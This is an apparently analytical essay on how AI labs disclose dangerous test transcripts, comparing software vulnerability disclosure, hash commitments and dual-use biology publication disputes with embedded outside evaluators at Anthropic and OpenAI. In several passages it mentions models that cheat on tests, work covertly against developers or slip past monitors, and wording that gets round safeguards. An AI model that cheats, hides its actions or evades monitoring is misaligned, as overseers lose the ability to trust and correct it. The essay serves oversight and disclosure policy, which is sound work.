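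In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

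The dispute was about research as well as publication. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research. The labs announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the work, because others would make the same discoveries. The public had very little information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the labs' statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe was imminent, but noted that the labs wanted everyone to switch to the new standards faster.

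A 90-day deadline would be a poor fit here. No single maker can fix a weakness in mathematics, and the labs expect to take until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. Many organisations will take longer. The labs were therefore right to withhold the methods and tell people what to switch to. They could have been more specific about which systems to replace first, although even that might give attackers a useful clue. For now, outsiders can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat.

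### Hash commitments

A lab can withhold a document and still prove later that it had the document at a certain time and hasn't changed it since. It does this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different string. With a good function such as SHA-3, nobody can feasibly reconstruct an unknown, unpredictable file from its string, or create two different files with the same string.

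1. The lab finishes the document and computes its hash.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the document private.
3. Outsiders save a copy of the hash and note the date.
4. Later, the lab publishes the document.
5. Anyone can compute the document's hash. If it matches the saved copy, the lab had exactly this document on that date.

Anthropic used this method on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they couldn't describe over 99% of the flaws the model had found, because the software's makers had not yet patched them. Instead, they published hashes of more than a dozen reports and attacks, including some for web browsers and the Linux operating system. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For flaws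 reported by April 7, that meant August 20 at the latest. In July, the post still showed hashes for flaws that had been unpatched in April, which was within the limit.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a hash proves nothing about a document's contents, and that the files could be empty. Readers in April therefore had to take the claims on trust. The hashes would help them check later whether Anthropic had exaggerated, as long as it kept its promise to publish.

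Anthropic later created a public ledger of hashes for the flaws its models find. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed it about three weeks after its launch. He found that the policy gave two different times for publishing details, as soon as a flaw was fixed and 45 days after the fix. He also found that ten flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and that the one numbered flaw in the April announcement was missing from the ledger. By November 2, the missing flaw was on Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to software projects, which had fixed 629 of them, or about one in eight. At that rate, many details will be published because a deadline has passed, before the flaws are fixed.

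The ledger's rules are mostly good. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to recompute a hash and says the company never removes one, even if it withdraws the finding. But the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first listed, so outsiders who want proof of timing need an independent copy of the page. The deadline also runs only from when Anthropic reports a flaw, so a hash can sit in the ledger with no deadline if the company never reports the flaw.

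A lab could use the same method for test transcripts, with a few changes. The most important is to hash each passage separately and then hash the list of those hashes. The lab can then publish a redacted transcript that shows a hash in place of each masked passage, and reveal passages one at a time as they become safe to publish. Readers can check each new passage against its hash without seeing the rest. If Anthropic had published such a list with its July summary, readers in September could have confirmed that the PyPI transcript was unchanged since July, apart from the marked redactions.

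Short passages need extra protection because people can guess them. For example, an ordinary computer could hash all of the roughly 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older, shorter type and find the one that matches a published hash. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses, gives a similar warning about short passwords. The remedy is a salt, a long random string that the lab adds to each passage before hashing it and keeps secret until it reveals the passage.

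Hashes would also make random samples more trustworthy. If the lab's numbered list of runs included each run's hash, the lab could not replace a run after an outsider had picked it. The lab could still leave a run off the list, or hash a transcript that an agent had already falsified, so someone independent would have to compare the list with the lab's computing records.

### Where the comparison fails

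Coordinated disclosure works well when a flaw is in a named product and its maker can fix it. Many passages in hacking transcripts describe such flaws, but a model's general hacking skill is not a flaw of this kind. If GPT-6 Astra can break into browsers, browser makers can fix the flaws it used, but the model will probably find others. OpenAI can add safeguards to its own product, but it can't remove the skill from the open-weight models that catch up some months later, so labs can't time publication to a patch.

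When a test reveals a tendency to cheat or to ignore evidence that a target is real, the lab can train the model to behave better but can't easily prove that the tendency is gone. An attacker usually gains little from learning that a model cheats, so the lab doesn't need to wait for a fix before publishing. Exceptions include descriptions of how to trigger the tendency in a released model.

Software and AI disclosure also differ in who controls the deadline. Project Zero can hold Apple to a deadline because it has the details and will publish them whatever Apple does. A lab that tests its own model is both the finder and the maker, so no outsider can publish in its place. Anthropic missed its one-week deadline for the PyPI transcript by almost five weeks, and readers had no way to enforce it. Labs could give an outside reviewer a copy of each withheld transcript, with the right to publish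 it on an agreed date unless the lab explains in public why it needs longer. CERT/CC has a similar role with software makers, who can ask for more time but don't make the final decision.

### Rules for the passages in a transcript

A lab can sort passages by asking who can remove the danger and how outsiders will know that they have done so.

| Passage | Who can remove the danger | Rule |
|---|---|---|
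| The test's conditions, the score, dead ends, and reasoning about whether an action is allowed | Usually nobody needs to | Publish with the result, after masking anything listed below |
| An unfixed flaw in a named product | The product's maker | Publish a hash at once. Reveal the flaw about 30 days after the fix, or at a deadline set in advance |
| Working attack code | The maker, then users as they update | Give it to reviewers. Mask it in public until few users remain exposed |
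| Passwords and access keys | Their owner | Mask permanently, after telling the owner |
| Wording that gets past a released model's safeguards | The lab | Treat the lab as the maker, with a deadline of 30 to 90 days |
| Tools and prompts that make a model better at hacking | Nobody | Review every six months, and publish once open-weight models do as well without them |
| A weakness in cryptography that people use | Everyone who uses it | Publish what to replace. Hold the method until the important systems have moved |

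The deadline for an unfixed flaw should depend on whether the maker is progressing toward a fix, as in Anthropic's policy, which allows a 14-day extension. Deadlines make sense in software disclosure partly because they pressure the maker, and the lab can apply that pressure through an ordinary report without publishing the transcript.

Biology passages don't fit in this table, because there is no fix to wait for.

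OpenAI's 41-hour attack on a browser shows how the rules would work. On the day it releases the system card, OpenAI could publish the prompt, a timeline, the failed attempts that reveal no flaw, and hashes of everything else. About a month after the flaws are fixed, it could publish them and the reasoning that led to them. It could keep the attack code and the reusable instructions that coordinated the 64 subordinate agents masked for longer.

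## Publication disputes in dual-use biology

Dual-use research produces results that could be used for good or harm. Biologists can't use a software-style deadline to decide when to publish a dangerous result, because there is no fix to wait for. They have argued instead about whether to publish the details at all, and who should get them if a journal doesn't print them. Between 2012 and 2018, journals published two bird flu experiments in full after months of dispute, a report on a new toxin without its gene sequence, and an account of rebuilding a lost virus, though many biosecurity experts thought the account should have stayed private.

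### The bird flu experiments

The H5N1 strain of bird flu began infecting people in 1997. It seldom spreads from one person to another, but it often kills. By May 2012, the World Health Organization had counted 604 confirmed cases and 357 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily among humans. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), each made a version that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

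Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before publishing it. He called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. After that, it was public knowledge that the experiment had worked, and a journal could withhold only the details of how it was done.

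The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The board had no power over *Science* and *Nature*, the journals that had received them. In 2005 it had recommended full publication of papers on the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. Paul Keim, who chaired the board during the H5N1 dispute, later said he wished it had taken more time over that decision, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. But in December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to print the H5N1 papers' conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. In a joint article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members explained that they had found the risk of public harm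 to be "of unusually high magnitude".

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year.

In February, 22 people, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva and read full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. From a public health perspective, it preferred to publish them in full after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety.

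The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, once he had clarified several scientific points. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22.

### What divided the board

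Supporters of publication expected the results to help laboratories that monitor bird flu look for the same mutations in wild viruses and warn governments early. The results could also guide decisions about vaccine stockpiles. Countries where H5N1 circulates send virus samples to foreign laboratories, and they might cooperate less if the United States withheld what scientists had learned from the samples.

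The six dissenters agreed that cooperation mattered but doubted that the results would help much in the near term. They argued that natural viruses might evolve by a different route, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. Laboratories that concentrated on Fouchier's mutations might also miss more important ones.

The board disagreed more sharply about how dangerous the viruses were. The majority concluded that neither paper described a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air, so nobody could soon misuse the information. The minority thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as pathogenic as the H5N1 strain it came from. Gottron and Shea report that Fouchier had said it spread less well and made ferrets less ill than seasonal flu. The WHO group pointed out that neither experiment was designed to measure how deadly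 or transmissible the viruses were. The board therefore had to vote without good data on the danger, which was the most important question.

The board also changed its mind partly because it had fewer options. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had essentially ruled out redaction before the March meeting, which left members to choose between full publication and none. Some of the 12 may still have thought a redacted paper would be best, so it would be a mistake to read the vote as a finding that the December advice was wrong.

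Michael Osterholm, a board member who remained worried about Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that the meeting had been set up to produce this outcome. In a letter that leaked to *Nature*, he wrote that researchers with an interest in the decision had dominated the presentations. He had suggested disinterested scientists with relevant expertise, but NIH had not invited them. He also said that nobody doing frontline flu surveillance had attended, although surveillance was a main argument for publication. NIH's Amy Patterson replied that he had not commented on the draft agenda when she sent it out, according to *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, an article from the news service of CIDRAP, the research centre Osterholm directs. Her reply addresses his complaint about procedure better than his point about balance. The board needed flu specialists to explain the experiments,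 but it could have heard from more people with nothing to gain.

### Why selective access failed

In December, the board had expected the government to give the full methods to scientists with a legitimate need for them. The government said it was working on such a system, and the editors of both journals waited to hear how it would work before deciding whether to cut details from the papers, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The policy scholar John Steinbruner was frustrated that no system existed. He and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need one.

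The WHO group asked who would qualify for access, who would decide, how to send the details securely, and whether they would stay confidential. Nobody could answer quickly, because any system would have had to comply with the laws of many countries and establish who was liable for a leak. The group also thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts, since the techniques were not new. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Kenneth Berns, a member of the US board, as saying afterwards that "no agency was willing to take it on".

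Even a well-run system might not have kept the methods secret, because so many people needed them. Suppose 400 people in flu laboratories around the world had received the methods, and each had a 0.5% chance per year of leaking them, accidentally or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak within a year would be 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten people, it would be about 5%. Restricted access is therefore much more promising when a few reviewers need to check the material than when hundreds of people need to use it.

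In March, the board still said that a system for sharing sensitive results was critically needed, and the dissenters agreed. Osterholm predicted that the problem would return with the next paper, because he had heard at the meeting that Fouchier already had another result.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government tried to control Fouchier's paper with export law. European rules require a licence to send certain dual-use technology outside the European Union, but exempt basic research. The government decided that the paper did not qualify for the exemption, so Fouchier needed a licence to send it to *Science*, an American journal. If he had sent it without one, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Many scientists called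 the requirement censorship. Fouchier applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on April 27, 2012.

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court over whether a government may demand a licence for such a paper. A Dutch court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015. UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, dates the annulment to June 22, while Arms Control Law gives July 15. The appeal judges held that the lower court should never have taken the case because Fouchier already had his licence, so they left the question unresolved.

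Unlike the American board, the Dutch government had the power to stop publication. But export law is poorly suited to this purpose. It applies when information crosses a border, which has little to do with how dangerous the information is, and a paper published online reaches every country at once. The government also used it only after the experiment was finished and its main result was known.

### A toxin without its gene sequence

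Botulinum toxin causes paralysis. Doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, which are antibodies matched to each type of toxin. In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from an infant with botulism made what looked like a new type, the first in about 40 years. In their tests, the standard antitoxins did not work properly against it. After consulting several US government agencies, they withheld the toxin's gene sequence until an effective treatment was available.

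Redaction was easier here than in the flu case because the sensitive part was a single item, and the paper was still useful without it. Public health workers could also respond to the warning without the missing item. The strain went to a few laboratories equipped to handle it, including ones at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

FDA scientists and their colleagues published the strain's genome in late 2014, a little over a year after the first report. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. In 2015, CDC researchers reported that the existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it, which meant the secrecy had been justified by a mistaken belief that no treatment existed.

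Barash and Arnon were still right to be careful, given what they knew in 2013. A year's delay probably did little harm, and they could hardly have withdrawn the sequence after publishing it if the fear had proved correct. But the case shows how secrecy can keep a mistake from being found. The argument for withholding the sequence relied on the antitoxin result, and most specialists had neither the sequence nor the strain they needed to check it. They needed the strain most, because only a test with the toxin could confirm or refute the result. Reviewers of a dangerous capability test may similarly need the model as well as the transcript.

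### Horsepox

In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had rebuilt the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox has probably died out in nature and is not known to pose much risk to people. But it is closely related to smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Officially, only two laboratories still hold the smallpox virus.

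Critics such as Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, argued that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox. It showed that a small team could rebuild a virus in the same family, at a reported cost of about $100,000, and it gave practical details that might apply to smallpox. The critics also thought the benefit was small, because the researchers hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine when licensed vaccines already existed. Lederman was chief executive of Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which paid for the work and wanted to sell the new vaccine.

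Evans replied that this result had been foreseeable since scientists built poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and that governments should prepare for a world in which it is possible. A dual-use research committee reviewed the paper for *PLOS ONE* and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, because the researchers had used known methods and provided no new information that specifically enabled the creation of smallpox.

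A complete worked example can spare a less experienced team many failed attempts, so the paper could help someone even if the committee was right that no single step was new.

Two other journals had turned the paper down before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. If each journal has an independent 20% chance of accepting a risky paper, authors willing to try five have a 67% chance of publishing it. When several parties can each release something, the one least worried about the risk decides for all of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It could also affect AI labs that separately reach the same dangerous finding, unless they agree on how to handle it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptography results.

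### US policy since 2012

The United States had no general policy for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's when the dispute began. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the policies that followed. A policy released in March 2012 required extra review of federally funded work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins if scientists could reasonably expect one of seven effects, such as easier transmission. It would not have covered the horsepox project for three separate reasons: the researchers worked in Canada, used private money, and studied a virus that was not on the list.

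The Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing risky proposals for H5N1 research in 2013 and for research on a wider class of potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. Holding these reviews above the level of the funding agency was meant to reduce the agency's conflict of interest. But the department reviewed only four projects in seven years under the 2017 rules. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might qualify. Either many of them misunderstood the definition, which Epstein says is possible, or the system missed most of the work it was supposed to review.

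In May 2024 the government combined these rules into one policy, which still covered only federally funded research. Epstein objects that it dropped an important principle from the earlier rules, that scientists should not make a pandemic pathogen out of one that would be unlikely to cause a pandemic if left alone. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The order also required a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

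The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. One of the seven is the reconstruction of an extinct pathogen, so the policy would cover a federally funded horsepox project. Serious consequences can include an information hazard, so what scientists learn can count against a project, as well as what they make.

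Under the policy, a single independent body will review research that might fall under the ban. It must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Each year it can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work raised no concern. The audits are a sensible response to the earlier system's four reviews, because a body that sees only what researchers choose to send it can't tell what it is missing. The body's independence is less certain, since the funding agencies set it up.

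The government's health preparedness agency describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" (ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)), but many scientists disagree. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording could cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The complaint about wording is fair, because applicants may find it hard to tell whether their work has "a substantial risk" of a listed outcome, which rules out federal money, or "could potentially" lead to one, which allows funding after review. The 2025 suspension remains in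 force until the agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews.

The policy is much less demanding of journals. It only suggests that they consider stricter review for risky manuscripts, and it doesn't create the restricted-access system that the board called for in 2012. It also places no requirements on most purely computational research, which would include most biology tests of AI models.

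### Review before the work begins

The board concluded in March 2012 that someone should identify dual-use problems early in a project rather than when a paper is ready to print. By then the board could only recommend publishing, cutting or suppressing the H5N1 papers, and cutting had already proved unworkable. A reviewer who had seen the proposals before NIH funded them could have asked for a less dangerous starting strain, a safer way to answer the same question, or an agreement on who would receive the results. NIH could also have refused to fund them. Epstein points out that the 2012 policy would have caught both proposals if it had existed in time.

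Early review can't catch everything. Some virologists object that nobody knows what an experiment will produce until somebody does it. Epstein answers that reviewers can only go by what they reasonably expect, since they can't wait for a project's results to decide whether it should start. But the botulinum strain came from a sick infant, so nobody could have reviewed its discovery in advance. For surprises like this, the 2026 policy requires scientists to stop work that may meet the definition of dangerous research and report it within 24 hours.

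AI labs plan most of their tests, so they can make many of these choices early.

| Stage | What biologists and their funders can still change | What an AI lab can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Whether to do it, the organism, the method, who will receive the results | The test task, the contract with outside testers, who will receive the transcripts |
| During the work | Stop after an unexpected result and warn the funder | Stop the run, preserve the transcript and warn anyone affected |
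| Before publication | Publish, cut or withhold the paper | Publish, cut or withhold the transcript |
| After publication | Very little | Very little |

The first row is the most useful for biology tests. A lab testing whether its model can diagnose a failed experiment could run most of the test on harmless laboratory organisms and publish those transcripts. It would then need only a few sessions on dangerous agents, and it could plan from the start to keep those sessions private. The lab would have to check that the harmless version measured the same skill.

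### What AI labs can and can't borrow

Biologists and AI labs have opposite incentives when deciding what to publish. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish because scientists build careers on their papers, and governments asked them to hold back. AI labs get little scientific credit for a test transcript and have commercial and legal reasons to keep it private. A board like the American one, which can only advise authors to publish less, would therefore not help when labs publish too little. Reviewers of AI tests should also be able to recommend that a lab publish more, and to say publicly when the lab refuses.

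A lab's conflict of interest is also more serious than the one Osterholm complained about. The flu scientists at the March meeting had an interest in their field's freedom to publish, but they did not sell the virus, and the board did the voting. An AI company judges how dangerous its own product is, decides what the public may read about it, and earns money if customers and regulators are reassured. Labs could easily copy two of the 2026 rules by naming the people who review their redactions, along with any conflicts of interest, and letting those people audit a random share of the transcripts that staff marked as too dangerous to publish.

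The lesson about access applies well to AI labs. Before a lab redacts a transcript and promises the rest to "qualified researchers", it should decide who qualifies, who approves requests, where people will read the material, and what happens after a leak. Otherwise it will be in the same position as the US government in December 2011. The lab's task is easier, though, because a few reviewers can check a transcript, while flu surveillance needed hundreds of people in many countries.

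Publication can't be undone, so in biology wrongly withholding something is usually safer than wrongly publishing it, but only if somebody later reviews the decision. The botulinum sequence came out partly because other laboratories had the strain and could sequence it themselves. Outsiders have no copy of an AI lab's private transcript, so a decision to withhold it could easily become permanent. A lab that withholds a biology transcript should set a date, perhaps a year away, for someone who didn't make that decision to review it. The reviewer may well keep the transcript private, but should have to give a reason.

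## Giving outside reviewers the transcripts without publishing them

A lab can keep a transcript private but let a few outsiders read it and publish their conclusions. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that evaluators would work inside their companies on roughly these terms. How much the public learns depends on which transcripts the lab shows the reviewers and how much of their report it can cut.

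### What a lab and its reviewers have to settle

Suppose a lab has run a hacking test 205 times and doesn't want to publish the transcripts. It has to settle five things with its reviewers:

1. Who reads the transcripts. The reviewers should know the subject, and shouldn't own shares in the lab or depend on it for money.
2. Which transcripts they read, and who picks them. Ideally, the reviewers draw runs at random from a complete list and can also ask for particular ones.
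3. Which other records they get, such as the test's documentation.
4. Whether they can run the model themselves.
5. Who can cut their report, on what grounds, and whether they can tell readers about the cuts.

Reviewers need the other records because a transcript often shows what went wrong but not why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. They want developers to keep these records and provide them on request. In the invented bakery test, a reviewer would need the documentation to learn that the secret phrase was in the wrong place.

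*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes between access to a model, information about it, and time to evaluate it, then combines the first two into three levels. At the first level, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but learn little else about it. At the second, they also get substantial information about the model and a limited view of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the third, they can inspect everything and retrain the model. The paper suggests the first level for a minor update and the third for a model with a large jump in abilities, or when the decision to release depends on the result.

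Reviewers who only want to check a transcript may not need the deepest access to the model. To restart a run partway through, they need an interface that accepts an edited transcript, which ordinary customers often don't have, but not a copy of the model.

It is easy to underestimate how much time outside reviewers need. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. One person needs about a week just to read thirty long runs, so that schedule leaves little time to rerun anything.

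### The agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto METR's conclusions.

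These terms are much better than the ones METR worked under earlier in the year. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In August, OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Transluce, which builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work.

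| Reviewer | What it examines | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks from the company's models, with access close to an employee's | Its own assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks | Its own assessment |
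| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out shared rules on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request cuts to the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the deal.

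Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. This is a reasonable way to keep gossip out of a report, but it makes transcripts more important. For example, a reviewer with a monitor's records can establish that the monitor often fails without needing the company to confirm an engineer's remark.

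OpenAI chose which training run METR would examine, but it chose the largest to date, so it would be hard to accuse OpenAI of picking an easy one. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It can search the records of training and test runs, read what the monitors flagged, and experiment with checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different stages of training). This comes close to letting reviewers choose their own sample.

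OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees, though he was glad that OpenAI had picked credible partners when nobody was forcing it to.

The larger gap for dangerous capability tests is that OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, not on whether a model can build a browser attack or plan an experiment with a pathogen. Early access is valuable for alignment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. But labs have the best reason never to publish biology transcripts,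 so the public depends most on private reviewers for those. Anthropic works with SecureBio, which has the right expertise, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

### When the public version misleads

Examples withheld from the public lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring in its October review. This is the clearest evidence that a careful reader of a redacted document can get the wrong impression. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. The older terms allowed Anthropic to veto or cut the review, but it did neither.

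METR's best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

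The withheld examples didn't overturn the conclusion that the risk is low, but they matter for judging how long it will remain true. Readers who think good monitoring keeps the risk low will expect it to stay low when Anthropic releases a stronger model, while those who think the models aren't yet capable enough to be dangerous will expect it to rise. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold each example, and outsiders can't judge how serious the examples were. But it could have avoided much of the problem by saying publicly that the examples made its monitoring look worse.

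A second case is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It doesn't involve test transcripts, but the public and private versions of the text are easy to compare. In August the company told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", a figure that matters for its early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low. The private version then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

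The public sentence gave a plain no, which was consistent with the company's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It's hard to see what a competitor would have gained from reading "probably just under two, possibly over".

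Reviewers with private access can also disagree openly with labs. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, states that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion. This is some evidence that METR doesn't merely endorse whatever a lab shows it.

### Who checks the redactions

Anthropic removes text from its risk reports if publishing it would risk misuse, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighs the public benefit, and asks reviewers to comment on the cuts. According to Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview, these reviewers include outsiders and an internal Stress-Testing Team, and the company's technical employees can generally read the removed text too.

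The public version marks at least some of the cuts. In one footnote, for example, Anthropic discloses that it removed something "for intellectual property protection" from a discussion of whether earlier models' good behaviour is evidence about the new one. Readers can see where the cut is and why Anthropic made it, but not whether the missing text strengthens or weakens the argument. An outside reviewer who had read the missing text could tell them in one sentence, without revealing the text itself.

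Internal reviewers know the material best, but they work for the company and may own part of it. External reviewers can judge the redactions only if they see both the redacted and unredacted versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was a good precedent because Anthropic sent METR both drafts. Later reviews have been less consistent. METR (2026) received the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, but in its review of the February report METR didn't assess whether it was appropriate to leave out the non-public evidence, so the public can't assume that a reviewer who read the full text has also approved the cuts.

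Anthropic has also used its own models as reviewers. Its August risk report contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. In an August exercise on redactions, a Claude model judged that one incident Anthropic had fully redacted could have appeared in abstracted form. This sounds plausible, because an abstract account could cover what kind of limit the model ignored, whether a monitor detected it, and how staff responded, without naming a system or describing a method.

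The reviewing model had a conflict of interest because Anthropic trained it and it was judging what the public may read about Anthropic's models, possibly including itself. Training could bias a model either way, making it defer to the company or object to secrecy by reflex. An objection to the company's decision deserves a little more weight than an approval, but not much. But a model can examine every cut in a report of several hundred pages, which few people will do. A lab that wanted a more independent opinion could run another developer's open-weight model on its own computers, so that no confidential text leaves the lab.

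The cuts became much larger in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers this, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's October announcement had promised only narrow redactions, but for this assessment the company could remove anything non-public. METR had started the work in August, so older terms may have applied.

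Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, because a faster race between labs could leave less time for precautions. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing. The stated reason also leaves out the benefit to the public, which the rule for risk reports takes into account.

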